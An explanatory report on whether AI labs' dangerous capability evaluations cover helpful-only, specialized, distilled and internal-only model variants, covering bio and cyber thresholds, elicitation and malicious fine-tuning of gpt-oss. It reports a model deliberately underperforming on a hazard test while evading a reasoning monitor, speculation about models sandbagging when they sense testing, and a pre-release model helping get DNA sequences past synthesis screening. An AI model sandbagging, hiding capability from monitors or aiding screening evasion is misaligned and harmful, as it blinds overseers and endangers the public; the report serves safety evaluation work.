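# Do dangerous capability evaluations cover AI labs' specialized and internal model variants?

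## Dangerous capability tests and the versions of a model a lab keeps

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for skills that could help someone cause mass harm, mainly building biological or chemical weapons and breaking into computer systems. They also keep other versions of those models, including some with extra training in biology or cybersecurity, some that rarely refuse requests, and some that are used only inside the company. This section is about whether the tests cover these versions too.

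Dangerous capability evaluations cover specialized and internal model variants only in part. Developers test the model they are about to release, often together with a copy that rarely refuses requests, and have published results for some specialized versions offered to approved customers. They have published far fewer results for versions that only staff use, and whether anyone has to test those versions depends on the wording of each company's policy and on which laws apply.

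### How the tests work

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, regardless of what it would do by default. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three common approaches. The quickest is to give a new model the same questions as an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse, testers may stop there. A more demanding approach is to test for a particular skill that experts believe is a barrier for would-be attackers, such as laboratory technique. In the third approach, novices simulate the real steps of part of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds.

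The results need something to stand against. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous skill, named in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. Developers set out their thresholds in frontier safety policies, the published documents in which they say which models they test for severe risks and what they do about the results. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such a policy, and nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

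OpenAI's policy has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle for a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention when connected to the right equipment. Anthropic has two similar thresholds. CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers models that can replace the handful of world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to make a new kind.

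These thresholds are written in words, but most tests produce numbers, so someone has to judge whether a model's scores meet the description. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in September, is a fair example of this process. On two long virology tasks, in which the model plans the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. It also scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. But on a test of designing DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1 and applied that threshold's protections.

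For CB-2, Anthropic relied more on expert opinion. Biologists who worked with the model gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert. Anthropic cited the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment as reasons to place it below the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the same verdict for the next model in the series but asked what kind of higher number would have changed it. The complaint is reasonable, because a score of 0.81 against a mark of 0.80 is one piece of evidence in a judgment and does not trigger anything automatically.

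Some thresholds come with an explicit rationale. In one protein test in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model has to pick the one candidate in five that binds to a target, and OpenAI proposes 50% correct as the level of concern. OpenAI reasons that biological projects involve many steps, so errors compound. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, all five work together about 59% of the time, compared with about 3% if each step works half the time.

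All of this assumes that the testers got the model to do its best. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing power and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability, and weak elicitation produces a low score that can be mistaken for safety. A model may score low because it lacks the skill, declined to answer, had broken tools, or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to aim for what a realistic adversary could get out of the model with its resources, and to leave some margin because outsiders often find better techniques within months of a release.

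Training is the strongest of these tools and matters most for variants. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Task-specific fine-tuning here means fine-tuning a model on a dangerous skill, or one close to it, to see how strong that skill can become. The Forum lists keeping models solely for assessment as a good practice. These models would refuse less and might also get this extra training, because a motivated attacker might manage something similar.

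### How one model becomes many

A developer first trains a large network on a vast amount of text and other data. This stage, called pretraining, produces an underlying model with broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving. Further training turns the underlying model into a usable assistant, and at this stage the developer can make more than one version. The general release is the version the developer offers to ordinary customers. A variant is any other version made from the same underlying model by further or different training.

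Anthropic's top generally available model is currently Claude Fable 5.2. The company also offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations in biomedical research and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so Mythos is not a specialized variant. Their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also had identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Testing what Mythos can do therefore also tests what Fable could do without its safeguards.

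Developers save copies of a model during training, known as checkpoints or snapshots. Most are unfinished versions of the model. Anthropic ran its biology tests on several snapshots of Mythos 5.1. These copies matter because a developer may test one and release a later one. The Frontier Model Forum warned in 2025 that methods for showing that little had changed between the two were not yet reliable.

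A refusal-free variant rarely declines requests, and developers usually make it for testing. Labs often call it "helpful-only", and Anthropic made one of Mythos 5.1. A specialized variant is trained further to do better in one field. For example, OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training its general model GPT-5.5 on additional life-sciences data.

A less obvious way to make a variant is distillation, in which the developer trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. For example, NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* page lists Meta's Muse Glimmer at about 29.6 billion parameters, or weights, and identifies Muse Spark as the model it was distilled from. A distilled model may share no weights with the original, so "variant" is a loose term for it, but it can still acquire the original's skills.

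Another type is the internal-only model, which only the developer's staff use and the developer does not plan to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one that OpenAI had in July, a research prototype comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol.

The categories overlap. A model would be specialized, refusal-free and internal-only if a team fine-tuned a checkpoint on biology, removed its refusals and did not release it.

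### More capable, or only more willing

A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because it refuses. Refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's results in expert testing, in trials that measure how much the model helps people, and in the automated CB-1 tests, so several of the scores Anthropic reported come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, could run an influence operation, meaning an organized campaign to manipulate opinion. The fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version tried, but remained well below the skill needed to run such an operation on its own. Without testing that version, Anthropic would have known that the model was unwilling but not whether it was able. On this kind of test, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 instead scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its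 thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test no longer seemed hard enough to separate strong models and because its targets were simulated people.

Removing a model's refusals mostly exposes ability it already had, while further training in biology can add new ability. When a specialized variant outscores the general release, either could be the cause, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone.

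A refusal-free variant is also an imperfect measure of skill. Anthropic's helpful-only model still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions. Expert testers found errors of scale and dose figures that proved to be guesses, and Anthropic suspects that such faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant than in the finished model. Both problems would lower scores.

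### Limited release and internal use

A limited release is different from use only inside the lab, though people sometimes call any model that the public cannot use "internal". In a limited release, the developer gives outsiders access to the model, but checks who they are and sets conditions. The main danger is that a customer, or someone who gains access through a customer, misuses the model.

An internal-only model has no customers to misuse it, but staff could, and thieves could copy its weights. The model could also do damage through its own actions once staff give it real work and access. Anthropic assesses this last danger separately, for models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some ability to act towards a goal while hiding it from oversight. A model can meet these criteria whether or not it is for sale.

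Refusal-free variants fit neither description well. Developers make them for their own testing, but Anthropic also lets some outside experts and evaluators work with versions that lack the usual training against harmful requests. People outside the company therefore use these models, even though they aren't offered to customers.

### Four test cases

Whether a testing rule applies to a version of a model can depend on a word such as "deploy", "release" or "new model", so the rule may cover one version but not another with much the same dangerous capability. Four cases help show which versions a given rule covers.

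- Case A is a biology variant that a developer sells to vetted customers. GPT-Rosalind is the real instance: it left research preview in September 2026, and eligible organizations anywhere can now apply for it, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets out. OpenAI trained version 5.5 on more biology and also trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, so it differs from the general release in capability and willingness at once.
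- Case B is a refusal-free variant that a developer keeps for testing, like the helpful-only Mythos 5.1. It has no added training in a dangerous field. What has changed is how readily it helps.
- Case C is an internal-only research model as large as the general release but trained for different skills. The OpenAI prototype supplies the size, and the different training is a stipulation. Scores from the release are a poor guide here, because the two models may have little of their later training in common.
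- Case D is a small biology fine-tune that one internal team uses. It is hypothetical, but easy to picture: a dozen researchers take the released model, train it for a few days on laboratory records, and use it to plan experiments. There is no launch, and so no obvious date by which somebody would have to test it. People elsewhere in the company may not know that it exists.

### The worry as an argument

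In a 2025 essay, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler criticized the lack of task-specific fine-tuning in safety tests. Adler argued that companies underestimate the risks when they don't test versions specially trained to show how capable a model can become at a task such as designing a novel bioweapon. Only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and Adler found little public evidence that it was doing so.

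These are versions that a company would build in order to test them. The discussion below the essay raised the further point that companies sometimes already have specialized versions for internal use, do not seem to test those either, and might well find that they outperform the unspecialized ones. Put together, the worry has three premises:

1. A variant can exceed the general release on a dangerous skill.
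2. Labs make such variants and use them.
3. Labs run their dangerous capability evaluations on the general release.

If all three hold, the published results can understate the risk from the models that a lab actually has.

Each premise can mean several things. "Exceed" could mean that a variant is more capable than the release or only more willing to answer. A helpful-only model can outperform a release that keeps refusing, even if it knows nothing more. "Use" covers selling a model to vetted customers, giving it to outside testers and running it among staff, which expose different people to different dangers. Test results depend on which version the testers ran and whether their elicitation included task-specific fine-tuning. Whether a rule required the test and whether the developer published it are also separate questions, because a company may test a variant voluntarily without disclosing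 it, or skip a test that its own policy requires.

The argument also assumes, without stating it, that elicitation on the general release falls short of what the variant can do. If testers fine-tune the release on the dangerous skill and try hard enough to elicit it, or leave a wide enough margin below the threshold, their result might cover the variant as well. One reader of Adler's essay argued that the most capable version of a model usually does not exist yet on the day of release, because people build it later through fine-tuning and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. On that view, testing every variant the lab has would still miss some of what the model will eventually be able to do.

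## How further training in one field can raise a dangerous capability

Variants are a concern because one of them could exceed the general release on a dangerous skill. How plausible that is depends on the effects of extra training, which vary and sometimes make a model worse.

Developers mostly use two methods of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect examples of good answers, or records of whole tasks done well, and adjust the model's weights until it tends to produce something similar. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to high grades. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to do something it has never managed. Reinforcement learning is more limited here, because a task the model always fails produces no successes to strengthen, but it suits skills that involve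 long sequences of actions, such as breaking into a network.

### What the extra training changes

The simplest change is in a model's willingness to help, because training that rewards compliance with harmful requests can remove its refusals. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured this effect in open models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They compared the models' dangerous capabilities in biochemistry and cybersecurity before and after removing the safeguards. The difference in capability grew with model size, which makes sense if larger models contain more knowledge for the safeguards to block.

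Training can also make a model more reliable at skills it already has. Suppose a model completes a certain kind of step in one attempt out of ten, and reinforcement learning raises this to eight out of ten. Even if the model has learned no new facts, its chance of completing all the steps in a task with five of them rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3.

An experiment on hacking agents shows how little compute this can take. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated attacker eight hours on an H100, a common data-center chip, to improve an agent. They tested the agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to exploit a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. Its score on one benchmark of these challenges rose by more than 40% relative to its starting score. The agent had no outside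 help, so the gain had to come from ability it already had. However, the attacker could change more than the agent's weights, so the result doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

New skill usually comes from human experts or a stronger model. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) used 486 successful capture-the-flag (CTF) runs by two other models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3-0324, to train Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better than Qwen3 models of the same sizes without this training. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on 164,269 recorded runs. They improved on their starting points by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software vulnerabilities, and by 10.49% across several sets of CTFs. The gains in both experiments look mainly like new skill,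 but neither experiment cleanly separates new skill from ability the models already had.

Some biology models work on genetic or protein sequences and aren't chatbots. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) lists fine-tuning on public biological data as one thing an attacker could do with such a model's weights. Because these models don't take requests in ordinary language, there are no refusals for fine-tuning to remove, so any gain from it would be a gain in capability.

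Skill in a harmless subject can also carry over to a harmful one. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training open models on harmless chemistry closed about 40% of the gap to an unrestricted frontier model on chemical-weapons tasks. This effect is the easiest for a company to miss, because a team could train a model on its own laboratory records, include nothing dangerous, and still make the model better at something dangerous. That is quite close to Case D, the small biology fine-tune that one internal team uses.

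A single training run can produce all four effects at once. Researchers have to test intermediate versions of the model as well to tell these effects apart, especially a version that has lost its refusals but is otherwise unchanged.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI did something close to this in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone could download the weights and train them further, so safety tests of the release alone would have missed much of the risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could become if someone else trained it further.

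The team calls its method malicious fine-tuning, a form of task-specific fine-tuning. The imagined attacker knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a model of this quality from scratch. The team took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system and starting from a nearly finished checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b.

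OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0%. With a little tuning, the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. OpenAI also reported results for this version.

For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, because earlier work at OpenAI had found that browsing substantially improved results on biological risk tests. The training data included public biology question sets, in-house material written with experts, and the browsing tasks behind OpenAI's Deep Research product. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, so the team had another OpenAI model, o3, insert mistakes into ordinary protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

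For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges at high school, collegiate and unclassified levels, and gave it a terminal, standard security tools and a web browser. The team reserved the professional-level challenges for testing and blocked websites that contained solutions.

The team compared the model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, whose weights OpenAI had not released. For biology, they used a version of o3 trained not to refuse requests. The comparison with o3 was the most important because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both fields.

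On biology, the results against human experts were mixed. The table combines the study's results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which gives more of the expert scores.

| Biology test | What it asks | Expert score | gpt-oss after biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts; the release scored 0% because it refused |
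| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' consensus answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

A "strong expert" here is one at the 80th percentile of the experts tested.

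The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, o3 is ahead on Tacit Knowledge too. The fine-tuned model generally outscored the open-weight models, but usually not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and within the noise of all three open-weight models on the long written answers. Its lead over them was statistically significant only on TroubleshootingBench, where the original gpt-oss was also significantly ahead of them.

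SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In SecureBio's broader work, which included manual probing by experts, the model remained below o3 in reliability and depth.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. The Gryphon result shows this most clearly, because the released model scored zero on questions that it could answer well once it stopped refusing. Training on data made to add skill did less, and the model still performed below the median expert at debugging published protocols.

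OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and trained it on about half as much biology data as a similar OpenAI model, o4-mini. In a side experiment, after both models received the same training to reduce refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. OpenAI took this to mean that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training the model on more biology text. Yet it also listed such training, including on the filtered documents, among the things that might have raised the scores. Nobody tried this training, so the experiment doesn't settle whether it would help.

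Cybersecurity training barely improved the model. Its score on professional CTFs rose slightly, within the margin of error, and was still 3 percentage points below o3's. None of the models broke into any of five simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals and adding browsing had helped most in biology, but neither helped here, because the original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks and the trained version didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Most of its failures were general: it lost track of time limits, had trouble using its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

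The team also tried supervised training on successful runs by a precursor of o3, and letting the model choose between several possible next steps. Nothing added more than four points. The team estimated that with retries alone, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

This result is odd because cybersecurity training clearly helped in the CTF-Dojo and Feyospace experiments. A likely reason is that gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning on coding and tool use, so it had less to gain. This is a guess, since the experiments used different models and tests. If it's right, a specialized variant should gain most where its parent has had little relevant training, and a lab's latest general model may have less room to improve in cybersecurity than a small open model.

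OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that even after this training, gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The study also found releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't substantially advance the frontier. This finding probably overstates what the model adds, because the team didn't give the rival open models any of the same fine-tuning and so underestimated their worst case.

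The first conclusion is harder to assess because it relies on a comparison with o3, which was itself close to the threshold. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, and a written test can't measure whether someone could do the work in a laboratory. The team acknowledged that its training data were small and patchy and its tools fairly basic, so a better effort might have found more capability. The relative results are still informative, but all of the models are now more than a year old, so the absolute scores are little guide to what current models can do.

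### METR's review of the method

SecureBio, METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang checked the fine-tuning method as outside reviewers. They made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI reports acting on 11.

METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI had asked for better ways to elicit dangerous capabilities or for additional tests. The suggestions had to matter for catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its report. METR says this didn't alter its conclusions, although at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published version.

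Much of the advice concerned ProtocolQA. It was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI had used on o3 where the model had not beaten the expert baseline, so it was a large part of the case for rating models below High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added the training data on faulty protocols, clarified its assumptions about the attacker, and reported results for the version of the model with only the refusals removed. Without those results, readers couldn't have told whether a model lacked the skill to answer or was refusing to.

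OpenAI rejected some of the reviewers' other suggestions. One was to give the model several attempts in every test and keep the best, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to drop ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same signal.

METR says OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. The more important disagreement is about the threshold for calling a model High. METR had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat, and OpenAI said it makes a holistic judgment. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had registered thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. METR counted this recommendation as only partly addressed. Outsiders can see that the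 fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, but without the thresholds they can't check how far either model was from High.

METR also notes that the review did not cover what would happen if an actor with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker improved the model. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights. An AI developer has even more resources, and can change the pretraining data, train for much longer and use data that nobody outside has. The gpt-oss result is a reasonable estimate of what a well-funded outsider could have done in 2025, but it is not an upper limit on what OpenAI could have made from the same model.

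### When the specialist falls behind

Training in one field can also make a model worse at others. The same weights support many skills, so changing them to improve one skill can damage another, which researchers call forgetting. Most dangerous tasks need a mix of skills, so a biology variant might know more virology than its parent and still be less useful for a long project if it had become worse at planning or using tools.

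Forgetting can be slight, however. *Bioalignment* (2026) fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models to look more favorably on biological approaches to problems. Their scores on five general benchmarks stayed within 2.5 percentage points of where they had started, and several rose a little. Because this was light training on small models, it shows that a specialized model can keep its general ability, but it is weaker evidence about a long training run on a large model.

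Tests can also underestimate a specialized model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that fine-tuned models sometimes gave their answers in slightly different formats, which could lead an automatic grader to score them too low. If a variant scores below the general release, testers should check for this before concluding that the extra training did not raise its capability.

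The other risk for a specialized model is that a newer general model overtakes it. The best-documented case comes from programming contests, which aren't dangerous but are easy to score. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared three of its models: the general model o1; o1-ioi, a version of o1 specialized for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI); and the later o3.

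To make o1-ioi, OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems. It also built a contest strategy in which o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. The system then grouped the programs that behaved alike on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. The results below are from simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that rates human competitors in much the same way as chess players.

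| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, from the extra training alone | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full contest strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early checkpoint | 2724 | 99.8th |

The specialist scored 541 points higher than its parent, but only 134 of those points came from the extra training. The other 407 came from how OpenAI used the model. o3 scored 510 points higher than the whole system, without a human-written selection strategy for coding. During training, it had learned some similar techniques, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

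The olympiad scores follow the same pattern. In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it around the middle of the field. A gold medal took about 360. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi would have scored 362.14. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 395.64 within the 50-submission limit.

This suggests that a specialized model's lead over the general release can be temporary. It doesn't prove that general training beats specialized training when both use the same computing power, because OpenAI trained o3 with much more than o1. A temporary lead is only partly reassuring for safety testing, because the specialized model was still ahead for a while and a lab can specialize the newer model too.

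The contest strategy also worked for models without the specialized training. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad by combining gpt-oss-120b with a similar system that generates many programs, groups them by behavior and ranks them. Evaluators could get this part of a specialized model's advantage from the general release too, if they put the same effort into elicitation.

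## Which version labs put through the tests

OpenAI and Anthropic report testing model variants that don't refuse requests, often with large computing budgets and a range of tools. Labs have published far fewer examples of training a model on the dangerous skill itself, although this training would come closest to showing what a specialized variant could do.

### Early and final checkpoints

Developers may begin testing on an earlier checkpoint of a model, because testing only the finished version would leave them little time to fix problems before launch. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its current flagship, on November 17, 2026, and gave outside testers at SecureBio access about three weeks earlier. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes what changed in that time.

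SecureBio asked the model to help get DNA sequences past the screening that gene-synthesis companies use. It ran this test with OpenAI's classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, switched off. The first version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them under the same conditions. Sometimes the model replaced the high-risk sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which reduces the direct danger but still gives the user a method that might work on the original sequence. SecureBio reported this after four days of testing, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

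Skill seems to have varied much less than refusals did. The four pre-release variants that SecureBio plotted scored between about 59% and 62% on the questions they didn't refuse in the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory questions. This doesn't show that an early checkpoint is always a good guide to skill, because these variants came from the same underlying checkpoint and differed in their safeguards. Several more weeks of training in biology or coding could well have moved the scores.

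Labs can avoid this problem for a released model by testing its final version. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight companies' tests in late 2025. It noted that four of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, ran their last round of safety tests on the version they released. This is good practice, but the results don't show what versions with different training can do.

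### Testing without refusals

Testers can deal with refusals by adjusting the scores or by testing a variant that rarely refuses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which covers the previous flagship, contains examples of both.

For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI tested the ordinary model and then recalculated each score, counting every refusal as a correct answer. The table compares both scores with the level at which OpenAI becomes concerned, which it bases on how human experts performed.

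| Biology test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit Knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The adjustment raises the model's score on Tacit Knowledge from well below the experts' score to above it, so the model exceeds the level of concern on three of the four tests instead of two. Tacit Knowledge has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or evasive answers, and 6 wrong answers.

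SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores instead of counting them as correct. On Tacit Knowledge this method would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%, which is also above 80%. The two methods can differ more when a model refuses many questions. Counting every refusal as correct gives the highest score the model could have achieved. Leaving refusals out gives a fair estimate only if the model would have done about as well on the refused questions as on the rest, which may not be true if it refuses the hardest or most specialized ones.

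For the Critical threshold, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version on tasks that involve predicting the results of real, mostly unpublished laboratory experiments. The helpful-only version was slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting which coronaviruses would enter which animals' cells (0.45 against 0.42) and slightly worse at predicting how mutations would affect a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). It was also somewhat better at predicting how a virus and its bacterial host would evolve together. Neither version reached OpenAI's level of concern on any of these tests.

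These small, mixed differences are consistent with the ordinary model already attempting the tasks. Testing a refusal-free variant reveals a lot about a released model that declines many questions, but it can't show what a variant with months of extra biology training could do.

Removing refusals also does not stop a model from hiding its ability. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch secret underperformance.

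The model was following instructions in that experiment, so the result doesn't show that it underperforms on its own initiative. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) raised the same concern about the next model's biology scores, partly because that model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. This is a suspicion, but it is harder to dismiss when the developer doubts that its monitors would notice underperformance.

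### Results with and without safeguards

SecureBio found the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals because it tested several configurations. With all of OpenAI's safeguards on, the system blocked every request for help with evading DNA screening during testing. Testers who saw only that configuration would have had no sign that the model itself would help with these requests.

SecureBio also tested a "railfree" variant, which has no biological safeguards in the model or around it. It refused nothing and scored 69.8% on the same task, slightly below the 72.8% that GPT-6 Astra's railfree version scored. This score measures skill, but testing only the railfree variant would not have shown whether the refusals worked.

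Labs have good reason to publish results both before and after safeguards, because different people face different safeguards. Ordinary customers face all of them. An approved customer may have the classifiers switched off, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards) might have much the same effect. Someone who stole the weights could leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals. A single score can't describe all of these situations, and a score with full safeguards describes only the safest one.

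Readers also need to know which configuration a score comes from. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports general benchmark scores measured with safeguards on unless it notes otherwise. Those scores help someone deciding whether to buy access to Fable, but they could understate what the same model can do as Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards.

Test results for one product can reasonably be applied to another when both use the same model. For an earlier pair of products, Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved, for example by deceiving people, and said Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same. This reasoning would be much weaker for a version with further training, since the training could have changed the behavior that was measured.

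### Computing power and tools

A model can often do better with more time to reason or more attempts, so its results depend partly on how much computing the test allows. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its capability tests at the maximum reasoning setting to find the upper end of what the models could do. It ran safety tests, such as those on disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest settings because most people use those. Both choices make sense, but two scores on the same page may come from quite different conditions.

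The number of attempts a model gets also matters. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared how seven companies brought out their models' abilities. Anthropic gave its model 30 attempts at each capture-the-flag hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, while OpenAI allowed 12 attempts. On multiple-choice questions about biological risk, OpenAI took the most common answer from 32 attempts. The Institute found no mention of such methods from Google DeepMind or Meta, and the other three companies had reported no tests.

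OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra much more extensively. Its experts gave the model web access, the highest reasoning setting and up to 64 subagents (additional AI agents working on parts of the task), and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on a build that turned out to lack some of the public version's protections. It adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also broke an operating system's protections within 12 hours.

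A short test with a few attempts would probably have missed this. However, OpenAI barred its experts from contributing ideas, to see what the model could do alone. It noted that most AI-assisted research on software flaws pairs the model with a person who suggests where to look and steers it away from dead ends. The result may therefore understate what a skilled attacker could do with the model's help.

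More computing power also can't improve a score that is already perfect. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated because the model memorized some old flaws from its training data. Either way, the test can no longer distinguish the released model from a more capable variant.

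### Training on the tested skill

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Steven Adler argued that every leading company should test versions of its models trained for a specific dangerous task, which only OpenAI had committed to do. Adler added that companies unwilling or unable to do this yet could make smaller improvements.

A commenter on the essay, whose team had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, was more critical. The commenter had warned at the time that the work would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. Colleagues had replied that they would add fine-tuning eventually and use weaker methods in the meantime. "Worse than useless" seems too strong, because models have since crossed some thresholds without fine-tuning, and a high score is informative however testers obtain it. The warning applies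 better to low scores, which can make a model seem safe when a modest amount of training would change the result.

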